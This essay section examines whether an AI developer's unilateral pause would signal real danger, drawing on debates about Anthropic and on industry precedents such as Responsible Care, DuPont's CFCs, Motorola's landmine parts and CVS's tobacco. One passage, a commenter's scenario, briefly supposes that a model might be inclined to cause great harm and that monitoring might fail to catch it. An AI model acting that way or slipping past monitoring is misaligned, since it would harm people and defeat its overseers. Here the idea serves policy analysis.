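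Several readers preferred milder options than shutting down. Anthropic could stop at Mythos 5 and go on selling it, or declare that its current series would be the last it trained from scratch. It could also put its research into making existing models more reliable and call that the frontier. The company would give up less this way, so these options are weaker evidence that it is alarmed. But it would keep an income and a laboratory, and its rivals could still see it as a competitor that was holding back.

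### A fictional pause and its critics

At the start of April 2026, a LessWrong contributor wrote a fictional news article imagining how the world would react if Anthropic stopped training new models but kept selling the ones it has. In the story, the company gives a one-sentence explanation that its safety techniques are not yet adequate for models this capable. AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion in two days, unnamed insiders offer conflicting accounts of what the company found, and five governments quickly issue a joint statement.

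Some readers found the optimistic part implausible. One pointed out that the article's own reporter keeps asking why Anthropic had stopped, and argued that a pause has failed if it leaves people asking why. The reader compared it to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" but gave no details, and he returned within days. On this view, Anthropic would improve safety only by convincing other specialists that there was something to fear, and showing its own moral seriousness wouldn't convince them.

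Thomas Kwa, another commenter, said he would think Anthropic irrational if the story happened today, and sketched a pause he thought could work. In his version, Anthropic has three independent reasons for trusting a model: it isn't capable of great harm, it isn't inclined to cause it, and monitoring would catch it. The company's safety researchers find that at least two of these have failed at once. With a two-month lead, the company tries the cheap remedies and then the expensive ones, and none clearly works. It has the UK's AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the evidence. It then presents the results to the other developers, some of which have seen similar behaviour in their own models. Only after that, Amodei goes to Congress and the United Nations with a draft policy. Kwa thought sensible government action would then be at least possible.

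The story's author accepted that the pause needed a better reason and that the governments had reacted too fast, and put the chance of adequate laws below one half. The author still defended a smaller claim, that a unilateral pause would be a major event with large effects. Kwa expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse for lack of money, but the author guessed that running existing models costs far less than training new ones, and that the products might stay competitive for six to twelve months.

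In Kwa's version, the company publishes evidence instead of making the sacrifice, so rivals can judge the danger directly. Potters and colleagues found that at 30 pence, fewer followers contributed when they knew the amount than when they had to guess it from the leader's choice. By analogy, if the published evidence shows a moderate danger, a rival may conclude that it is still better off building. Disclosure helps most when the danger is so great that each rival would gain by stopping alone. But followers in the laboratory knew that the leader had inside knowledge, whereas rivals of a company that stops without explanation may suspect bankruptcy or a publicity stunt.

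Publishing a detailed account of what frightened the company might help someone else build it. Private review by a few trusted evaluators avoids some of this risk. One commenter suggested a channel through which any chief executive could signal willingness to discuss a pause, with the system connecting them only if at least two had done so. This more modest version of the conditional pledge would reveal hidden support without requiring anyone to go first.

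### Leading from inside the race

Amodei's plan, which he calls the "race to the top", doesn't require a shutdown. He insists that it doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and it analyses risks in public so that society can oversee the industry better. It also counts on the pressure that its recruits put on the companies they turned down. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and he thinks people underestimate these forces because they are spread out and mostly implicit.

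The race to the top works differently from Hermalin's sacrifice. A shutdown is meant to change what others believe about the danger, while the race to the top is meant to change what they gain by copying, so a rival can respond to it without believing in the danger. In Perrigo's profile, Amodei describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma that he wants to abolish by giving everyone a reason to do the right thing. Jack Clark says in the same article that Anthropic's essential bet is that safer technology will make more money. If he is right, the example will spread because it is profitable, but that profit also makes it weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

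Amodei also admits to a conflict within the plan. A company can drive a race to the top from behind, but it has more influence when it leads, and "being ahead also accelerates the field". He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in balancing influence against acceleration, but judges that its record supports the strategy overall. This is the company's own assessment, and he does not estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the field.

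An early critic, commenting on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, complained that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that claimed to care most about safety, were speeding up AI by racing each other. The same commenter had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it. This is hearsay, and any such intention didn't last. According to Perrigo, Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model when Anthropic released it in March 2024.

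Zvi accepts that rivals copy Anthropic but sees this as part of the problem, because they copy its race to superintelligence along with its safety practices, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". He also uses Amodei's footnote to argue against him. If Anthropic's example would still influence rivals from second place, the company could keep much of that benefit while doing less to speed up the field. How good a trade that would be depends on how quickly its influence weakens as it falls further behind the leader, which nobody has measured.

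The complaint about the low bar follows from how the plan works. Rivals copy a practice when it wins them recruits or customers, so the practices that spread this way will roughly cover their costs. Publishing a risk report may do that, but leaving a profitable model unbuilt almost certainly won't. Perrigo quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, who welcomed the companies' voluntary policies but warned that they could easily give way to the profit motive unless governments built regulation around them.

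Amodei largely agrees with Strait. His November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can speed up its own development, and control the pace of frontier development. He describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as a first demonstration of these rules, so he now treats the example as preparation for a law that would bind companies that see no profit in following it. The main reason to doubt Dickens's plan is that legislators might not have listened as closely to a company that had left the industry, although Dickens would answer that they might listen more.

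Both men say that a company should stop if it can't build AI safely, but they disagree about who has to prove what. Amodei starts from the belief that safe AI is possible. Zvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if it isn't, and Dickens asks the companies to name the conditions under which they would shut down. Anthropic's position on this was once closer to that of its critics. In 2023 it wrote that signs of an unsolvable safety problem might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume that it might be facing one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. If it was facing one, its task would be to sound the alarm. But in a 2024 interview, Amodei told Perrigo that he couldn't credibly tell officials there was a clear and present danger without very strong evidence, which he didn't have.

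### Four readings of one refusal

If a leading company announced that it would not build its next model because the model would be too dangerous, outsiders could take this as a genuine warning, as marketing, as cover for weakness, or as an attempt to preserve its lead.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Independent evaluators examine the findings and agree; the company stops using the riskiest systems internally too | The company keeps the evidence to itself and carries on with the same research under another name |
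| Marketing | The announcement dwells on how powerful the system is; selected customers still get it; a share sale is near | Revenue falls, and the restraint outlasts the publicity |
| Weakness | Rivals already sell something better; money was short or senior staff had left beforehand | Customers and investors were still competing for what the company had to offer |
| Freezing a lead | The company wants everyone to stop at a level only it has reached, and keeps using its best model | It accepts terms that would let others catch up, or asked for the same thing when it was behind |

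A refusal fails the cost condition if it is marketing, because the rewards are too high, or if it comes from weakness, because the company has little left to lose. Financial records can help identify both, and a company about to list its shares has to disclose a good deal. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, already sees Anthropic's general conduct as marketing. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes Anthropic's safety policies as a "veneer" that the company used to market itself.

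The charge that a leader is trying to freeze its lead is harder to settle, because a frightened leader and a cynical one would both ask the others to stop now. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". American companies may find that reassuring, but a Chinese developer could fairly read it as an offer to stay in second place. The most useful clue is how the leader uses its best model in private. Anthropic, for instance, withheld Mythos but used it internally, which weakened the signal because internal use could widen its lead whatever its motive.

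Others can also learn from when a company ends its restraint, but the timing is easy to misread. Anthropic's stated fear in 2022 was of starting a race, and OpenAI had already started one by the time Anthropic released Claude, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Without that context, the release can look as if Anthropic's principles lasted only until a rival moved. A company can make its decision easier to judge by saying in advance what would lead it to resume. Outsiders can then check whether a promised safety result arrived, or know from the start that the restraint depended on a rival's release.

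Embedded evaluators could supply some of the evidence that outsiders lack, because they would see training runs and internal tests as well as finished models. They couldn't see motives, but motives and the size of the sacrifice matter much less once others can check the danger for themselves. An example set from mixed motives can also still have value. In the Nottingham experiment, leaders who contributed at 30 pence could expect to gain from being copied, and they led followers to contribute when most would have declined had they known the amount. Both players still earned more, on average, than players in pairs where the follower couldn't see the leader's choice.

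## Responsible Care in the chemical industry: joining versus complying

Responsible Care is a voluntary safety and environmental programme that began with a few Canadian chemical companies and spread to dozens of countries. Companies that join promise to handle chemicals carefully, reduce their pollution and talk openly with people who live near their plants. The programme is a good test of whether restraint that starts with a few companies can change a whole industry, because the US government collects emissions data from both members and non-members. Economists have used the data to check whether companies polluted less after joining.

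### From a dozen signatures to 45 countries

Canada's chemical producers drafted the first version of Responsible Care in 1979, although people usually trace the programme to the December 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 3,000 people. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004) describes that version as a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions. A dozen companies signed it publicly in 1983. Their trade association then asked the heads of all its members to sign, and several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had taken proper care. In 1984, after Bhopal and a poll showing wide public distrust, the association made signing a condition of membership. The Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care Commitments* (2024) dates the launch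 to 1985 and calls it a commitment by all the member companies, omitting the period when only a dozen had signed.

Dow Canada, one of the leaders, had a commercial reason to want its competitors to join. In the early 1980s it polled people at various distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. Dow's good conduct therefore did little for its image unless other companies behaved well too.

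The membership rule worked somewhat like a conditional pledge, since every company had to commit and none had to go first. Concerns about competition law did not stop the programme. The association twice asked Canada's competition authority for an opinion on it, and both opinions were favourable.

Trade associations in other countries quickly copied Responsible Care. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), date its adoption by the main US association to October 1989, though other accounts say 1988. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Britain's Chemical Industries Association says that it also adopted the programme in 1989 and required members to take part. Australia joined the same year. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, counted more than 30 countries with the programme, and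 by 2000 there were 45. The later versions were often weaker than the original. Moffet and colleagues note that many national associations did not make the programme a condition of membership, and that many in developing countries had no system for checking what companies did.

### What members had to do

American members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, accidents, workers' safety, transport, handling of products after sale, and relations with neighbours. They required companies to have procedures and specialist staff but did not specify what results the companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

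Each year, every company assessed its own progress and sent the results, signed by its chief executive, to the association. At first, only a consultant knew how individual companies were doing. Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association slowly increased the pressure. In 1996 it gave companies until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and began reporting the names of laggards to a committee of its board. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and show the ranking to members but not to the public.

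The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme. It says it never expelled anyone, though some companies reportedly resigned under pressure. King and Lenox attribute the lack of expulsions partly to antitrust law, which often restricts how far competitors can penalise one another. They contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the operators' own oversight body.

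Canada's programme was stricter. It introduced outside verification in 1994, and by 1998 two companies had left the industry association over the programme. The association had asked one of them to leave because it was neglecting public outreach. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care* (2018), a team of industry experts, public advocates and local residents visits each member every three years, and the association publishes the team's report.

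### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

Raw emissions totals would be misleading because chemicals differ in toxicity and big plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the reporting thresholds for the two chemicals. For each year and branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's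 score was the size-weighted average of its plants' scores.

Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, concentrated on chemicals, or had names that business students recognised. Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and branch were also more likely to join, as were companies in the dirtier branches. These differences were present at the start, and King and Lenox found no evidence that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left to avoid being associated with them.

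Responsible Care members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler analyses, they improved more slowly relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving, but few companies joined or left, so that test is weak. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not help than that it did harm. The industry as a whole cut its emissions faster after 1990, but members did not, so the acceleration came from non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to non-members.

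The finding has some weaknesses. Members would look dirtier than they were if they reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers. The same would happen if they produced more per employee, because King and Lenox measured a company's size by its number of employees. Their models also explain only a small part of why some companies improved more than others.

A more basic problem is that companies chose whether to join. A company might join to get help with plants that were hard to clean up, which would make the programme look less effective than it was, or to get credit for a cleanup it was going to do anyway, which would make the programme look more effective. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this by using instruments, which are factors that affect a company's decision to join but have no other effect on pollution at the plant being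 studied.

One set of instruments comes from the company's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme. But pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. These instruments don't work for companies with a single plant, so the other set uses whether a company belonged to the association before the programme existed and how common participation was in its branch of the industry.

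The final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. On average, a plant whose owner took part emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than a comparable plant whose owner did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from taking part was equal to about four years of reductions.

An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, with 2,735 plants, also found no reduction on average, but only some of its analyses found an increase, of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to a plant's size. The size of the harm evidently depends on the data and method, but the lack of an average benefit holds in both versions of the paper. The method also assumes that a company's plants don't learn cleaner techniques from each other. If Dow applied in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, the New Jersey plant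 would be a poor instrument.

The two teams agree that the programme didn't reduce members' pollution, but disagree about whether it increased pollution. This is partly because King and Lenox measured how fast companies improved, whereas Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared the pollution of similar plants and accounted for which companies had chosen to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust some of the data King and Lenox used to track changes in plant size. They say that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report this as 0.8, 8 or 80.

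### Why a company would join and not comply

Suppose that cleaning up a plant costs a company 10 and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 50, which all companies share in proportion to their sales. A company with 30% of the industry's sales gains 15, so it cleans up regardless of what the others do. A company with 2% gains only 1, so it leaves its plant as it is. But if signing the code and filling in the forms costs that company 0.5, and membership brings gentler treatment from regulators and neighbours worth 1, it will still sign. The small company then free rides on the reputation that the large one pays for.

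Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, in 2002 that many Responsible Care members were doing next to nothing, which wiped out the gains that companies such as DuPont had made (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*).

Companies with poor records have the most to gain from membership. Campaigners and lawyers are more likely to target them, and after an accident a member can say it was following accepted practice. King and Lenox compare this protection to insurance. It could explain why joining might even raise pollution, since a company that feels protected has less reason to try to reduce it. Because the code had no penalties, an insincere company could easily sign it, so outsiders learned very little from a signature.

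Outsiders could have corrected this by judging each company separately. Before the programme, companies responded to public pressure in different ways, which gave some clue to who was serious. King and Lenox argue that once they all displayed the same badge, it worked as a "smoke screen". Used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones won't pay extra for a good car, so its owner has less reason to sell it. Likewise, a member that cleans up gets no more credit than one that doesn't.

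Pressure from other members did not close the gap between joining and complying. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized members, which found four kinds of company. Some said Responsible Care had little effect on them, and some used it mainly for publicity. Others found it a useful way to improve their practices, and the most committed spoke of a whole new way of thinking. Nash concludes that inside the plants the programme tended to reinforce what managers already believed.

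However, nearly all 16 companies had changed how they dealt with outsiders. They involved their employees more in local community relations, and all of them now audited the companies that transported their chemicals. A handful had stopped using distributors that failed to meet the standard. This put pressure on the distributors, whose trade association adopted a code in 1991 and enforced it more strictly than the manufacturers enforced theirs. The association ended three memberships in 1995 and nine more after it introduced mandatory on-site audits in 1998. Distributors risked losing their suppliers if they ignored the code, while manufacturers risked very little by ignoring theirs. Nash adds that nobody had yet measured whether the stricter code led to better environmental results.

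### What outside auditors added

In the mid-1990s, the American association began offering voluntary checks. About half of its members had undergone one by July 2000. The checkers checked, for example, that a company had a plan for chemical spills, but did not judge whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

The association later made outside certification compulsory for its members. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the association announced the requirement in 2002 and launched it in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. Independent auditors visited companies' headquarters and some of their plants.

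The published version of that study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compares how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at plants outside the programme, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a new law or a fall in demand. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. The 2013 draft, which used a somewhat different sample, found that members polluted more than non-members throughout, although emissions were falling in both groups. It also found some sign that members started to do better in 2009 and 2010, so the benefit may have taken time to appear.

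In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic applied the same method to accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and again found no significant effect on their likelihood or severity. Accidents are rare, though, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

Auditing might still work under other conditions. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified plants reduced their pollution more than others. Vidovic and colleagues had expected the new Responsible Care certificate to have a similar effect because it was modelled on that standard. The results may differ because companies chose ISO 14001 individually, whereas the association imposed its certificate on every member, including the reluctant ones. Neither certificate limits emissions.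 Auditors confirm that a company has a system for setting goals and checking progress, but the goals themselves can be modest.

### The industry's own figures

The trade associations report much better results. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists improvements by its members since 2017, including falls of 6% in hazardous air pollutants, 39% in sulphur oxide emissions intensity and 14% in greenhouse gas intensity. It also reports that outside auditors check nearly 1,200 plants. The Canadian association claims that its members have cut their emissions of toxic substances by 90%, and Moffet and colleagues report that total emissions other than carbon dioxide fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while production grew.

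These figures may be accurate, but they don't show what would have happened without the programme. King and Lenox found that toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole American industry fell by almost 50% between 1987 and 1996, and that non-members improved at least as fast as members. An association could have truthfully announced a large cut by its members even if its code had achieved nothing. Intensity figures can also mislead, because emissions per unit of output can fall while total emissions rise. The independent studies end in 2010 and the American figures begin in 2017, so the programme may have improved in between.

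Moffet and colleagues don't attribute the Canadian cuts to Responsible Care alone. They also mention compulsory emissions reporting, a voluntary government scheme and legal limits on some substances, including CFCs. But members and outsiders, including officials and environmental advocates, told them the programme had helped ensure that all members made cuts, not just a few leaders. This would be an important achievement, and Canada's stricter rules make it more plausible there than in the United States. The evidence is people's opinions, though, not a comparison with companies outside the programme.

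### Heading off the law

Canadian company leaders hoped that voluntary action would prevent restrictive regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett explained in 2000 how this can work. In their model, people who want a stricter law must spend money and time organising to get it. An industry can therefore prevent the law by cutting pollution just enough that the further cuts a law would bring are no longer worth that money and time.

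Suppose a law would be worth 25 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10. If the industry does nothing, the public campaigns and gains 15. If the industry voluntarily makes cuts worth 16, the law would add only 9, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up slightly better off, and the industry avoids the stricter law. Maxwell and his colleagues set out the conditions under which both sides gain. They also found that American companies cut their toxic releases more where conservation groups had more members, presumably because the threat of a law was greater there.

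The public gains only if the pollution cuts are real. If politicians are satisfied with a list of companies that have signed a code, the industry can get the same relief for much less. King and Lenox argue that a fishing community that overfishes goes hungry, but a chemical company suffers from its pollution mainly when other people think badly of it, so its trade association can help by changing what people think instead of reducing the pollution.

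Every company benefits if the law is never passed, including those that did nothing to prevent it, so companies are tempted to free ride here too. But a programme can survive some free riding. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a theoretical study in which a critical number of companies cut pollution to keep a programme credible, even though others free ride, because a stricter law would cost them more.

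Governments regulated the industry despite Responsible Care. Canada strengthened its control of toxic substances with a new environmental protection act. In the United States, according to Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Responsible Care may still have delayed or softened some rules, since nobody can observe what legislators would have done without it. Its codes may also have given regulators a model to copy, which would be a good result for anyone who wanted the restraint to spread, because a law binds companies that never signed. But it was a problem for the association that once the law required most of what the programme did, outsiders lost interest and companies began to distance themselves from it. The association responded by introducing compulsory certification.

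### How to tell joining from complying

In this industry, adoption cascaded and compliance did not. Signing was public, and the association made it a condition of membership, so one company's signature gave others a reason to sign. Compliance was expensive and hard to see, so a company that cleaned up gave its rivals no comparable reason to follow. Such a gap can open in any industry, including AI, where developers publish their own safety policies. The research on Responsible Care suggests several ways to look for it:

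- *Look for a promise that a company could break.* Nobody can show that a company has failed at "ongoing reduction", but anyone with the data can check a promise to halve emissions in five years.
- *Count the penalties.* If a code has never led to an expulsion or a lost contract, either every member complies or nobody is enforcing it. The first is unlikely in an association of 191 companies.
- *Compare members with non-members, before and after.* If members cut emissions by 40% and everyone else by 45%, the members' press release will mention only the 40%.
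- *Ask who joined.* When a code attracts companies with unusually bad records, their later performance says as much about who joined as about what the code did. The same is true when it attracts the best.
- *Find out who collects the data.* King and Lenox could do their study because American law requires chemical plants to report their emissions. They warn that in many industries it would be almost impossible.

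Comparing members with non-members also gets harder as more companies join a code. Canada's association represented more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity, which left few large companies to compare its members with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in other concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt a code at the same time, which makes its effect difficult to identify. If all five or six frontier AI developers signed the same code on the same day, outsiders would have to look inside the companies to judge its effect.

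## Companies that stopped making a product, and whether others followed

No company had to give up a product to join Responsible Care. Some companies in other industries have given up products, which is closer to what an AI developer does when it declines to build a system. The best-known cases are DuPont and ozone-depleting chemicals, Motorola and landmine parts, the pharmacy chain CVS and cigarettes, drug makers and execution drugs, and IBM and face recognition.

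### DuPont and CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are non-toxic chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, and meanwhile lobbied against restrictions.

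The first company to act was a CFC customer, Johnson Wax, which makes household products. In 1975 it announced at a crowded news conference that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large consumer companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants. European governments declined to do the same, so producers there went on selling CFCs for spray cans. American producers had too many factories and could not raise their prices. By the early 1980s DuPont had identified possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs were on sale, and it stopped funding the research.

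In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would thin the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tested, and in September 1986 the company publicly supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was an important reason. CFCs earned little, while the replacements would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. Customers would pay those prices only if governments restricted CFCs everywhere. DuPont also expected a strict American law if it did nothing, and preferred a treaty. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough.

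Governments signed that treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987 and agreed to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that three senators challenged DuPont in February 1988 to keep its old promise. The chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in early March, saying the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month an international panel found that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% over some populated areas of the United States and Europe. About a week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, DuPont called for a total phase-out of products that brought it $600 million a year, but it did not say when it would stop.

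Inside DuPont, a vice-president named Malloy had argued that other producers would withdraw publicly if the company didn't. He wanted DuPont to announce first and take most of the credit. Petrova found a similar motive among the first states to support the landmine ban, which wanted to be seen as leaders. Malloy's reasoning also reverses the replaceability argument, since he expected rivals to give up the product if DuPont held back.

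By August 1988 two of the other four American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had also said they would leave the CFC business, and they too gave no dates (The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*). Makers of foam food packaging agreed with environmental groups to switch to a substitute that cost only slightly more (Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). European producers took longer. The German company Hoechst announced the end of its CFC production in September 1991, during talks with Greenpeace (Umweltbundesamt's *End of CFC production at Hoechst*). In February 1992 a British minister told Parliament that both British producers would stop by the end of 1995, when the government planned to end production anyway (Hansard's *HC Deb 21 February 1992 vol 204 c337W*).

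DuPont's influence on these decisions is hard to separate from the effect of the treaty. A manager at the British producer ICI said at the time that CFCs were clearly on their way out already, so DuPont's announcement was no great change. Maxwell and Briscoe give the announcement more weight. In their view, it showed that a transition was feasible, and the industry's position was critical when governments met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end production by 2000. DuPont probably influenced other producers mainly through governments, which then bound every producer in their countries, including those that DuPont had failed to persuade.

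Without the treaty, other companies might have taken DuPont's customers. An official of the air-conditioning trade association said in 1988 that he suspected somebody would fill the gap. He also hoped governments would not tighten the treaty, because his members' customers owned a lot of equipment that needed CFCs. Those customers still mattered years later. DuPont announced in March 1993 that it would stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, a year before the treaty required, but Roberts (1994) reported that it had agreed to continue until the end of 1995 at the request of the Clinton administration. Even a government that supports a ban can press a first mover to keep making the product.

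DuPont gained less from the replacements than it had expected. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a new chemical. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes. But the Environmental Protection Agency had projected in 1988 that the five American producers would make about $7 billion in extra profit from the treaty and the shortages it caused, so giving up CFCs was not the kind of sacrifice Hermalin had in mind.

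### Motorola and landmine parts

In 1995 a film crew in Cambodia recorded a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese landmine that contained a Motorola chip. Motorola investigated its exports and began talking to campaigners. In May 1996 Human Rights Watch told the company that its components were also in American mines, and an internal audit confirmed this. In July Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines, and sent its subsidiaries a 40-page manual on how to comply.

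Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) records how 47 American companies that had made antipersonnel mines, their components or the systems that scatter them responded when the organisation asked them to promise never to do so again. In the letter, which it reproduced, Human Rights Watch warned that campaigners would publish the companies' names and urge shareholders to act. By April 1997, 17 companies, including Motorola, had made the promise, 17 had refused and 13 had not replied in writing.

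The replies show that Motorola's example mattered. The president of AVX, which made capacitors, wrote that his company would take "the same position Motorola has". TLSI endorsed "the new Motorola policy", and several others used Motorola's wording almost exactly. Human Rights Watch thought that smaller companies in particular looked to Motorola for leadership on a moral question. Motorola, a prominent company, had given them wording that campaigners accepted and that lawyers could accept because it covered only knowing sales.

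Refusal to give up landmine work spread in the same way. Alliant Techsystems, the largest contractor, won $336 million in landmine contracts between 1985 and 1995. Its chief executive argued that responsible American companies had not caused the world's landmine problem and that campaigners should go after the governments that broke international law. CAPCO, a much smaller firm in Colorado, replied in almost identical words.

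Other replies came from companies that were out of the landmine business but would not formally renounce it. AAI, a defence company in Maryland, said it did not make landmine systems and had no intention of doing so. When Human Rights Watch congratulated it, AAI asked to stay off the list of companies that had renounced them. Parlex and Raytheon would not rule out returning because they avoided such broad statements on principle. In Responsible Care, by contrast, companies signed a code and did not comply with it.

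Pressure from an owner could change a company's position quickly. Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker, at first left open the possibility of supplying mine parts in unforeseen circumstances. Norwegian journalists then asked their government, which owned most of the parent company and had banned mine production at home, whether it would let an American subsidiary avoid the ban. Within days Dyno Nobel promised unconditionally not to supply the parts.

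The promise cost nearly all the companies little, as landmines did not appear to be a significant source of income for any of the 47. Human Rights Watch believed that nobody had made antipersonnel mines in the United States since November 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more before 2004 at the earliest. Because there were no orders, rivals had no business to take over, and the episode can't show whether the companies would have kept their word if the Pentagon had offered them a contract.

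Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* reports that 19 companies had made the promise by the end of 1997, and that in April 2000 the organisation wrote again to 27 that had not. One of them, Quantic Industries, had changed its position, and three seemed to have gone out of business. The norm had therefore reached more than a third of the 47 companies within a year of Motorola's announcement and then almost stopped spreading, while the landmine treaty was spreading fast among states. Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third hypothesis is about states, but anyone applying it to companies has to explain why the norm stalled in this case.

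American law did not permanently rule out landmine production either. The United States did not sign the treaty, and by 2000 it had neither banned nor suspended production. A later presidential policy did ban it, but Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* describes how the first Trump administration reversed that policy in 2020. These changes mattered because the companies' promises were too weak to rule out production on their own.

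### CVS and cigarettes

On 5 February 2014 CVS, the second-largest American pharmacy chain by number of stores, announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its 7,600 shops. It stopped that September and changed the parent company's name to CVS Health. It expected to lose about $2 billion a year in sales, less than 2% of its revenue. The company was trying to win business from hospitals and health insurers, and it said cigarettes had no place where people received health care.

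Target had stopped selling cigarettes in 1996, well before CVS did, and San Francisco and Boston had already banned pharmacies from selling them. *People over Profits*, a study of American retailers that gave up tobacco voluntarily, appeared a few weeks before CVS's announcement. It gives three reasons why a shop's decision might matter for health. Smoking is more common where there are more tobacco outlets, displays can trigger the urge to smoke, and the ready availability of cigarettes suggests to the public that warnings about them may be exaggerated.

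However, few customers notice when a small retailer stops selling a product. *Why California retailers stop selling tobacco products* (2011) describes group discussions with customers of shops that had stopped selling tobacco. In most groups only one or two people knew about the change, even where the shop had advertised it. Once told, nearly everyone approved, including smokers. One nonsmoker hoped it would set a precedent for other stores. A smoker who approved said there were "plenty of other places" to buy cigarettes.

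CVS tried to measure whether smokers simply bought their cigarettes elsewhere. In 2015 its research institute compared states where CVS had at least 15% of the pharmacy market with states where it had no shops, and reported that cigarette sales fell by 1% in the first group over the following eight months. Pharmacies sell only a small part of America's cigarettes, so a fall of that size would mean that other shops replaced only some of the lost sales. In the report's terms, *r* would be below 1. A 2017 paper in the *American Journal of Public Health* found that households that had bought cigarettes only at CVS were 38% more likely to stop buying them. Some of the paper's writers worked for CVS, and people who stop buying cigarettes may still smoke those that someone else buys.

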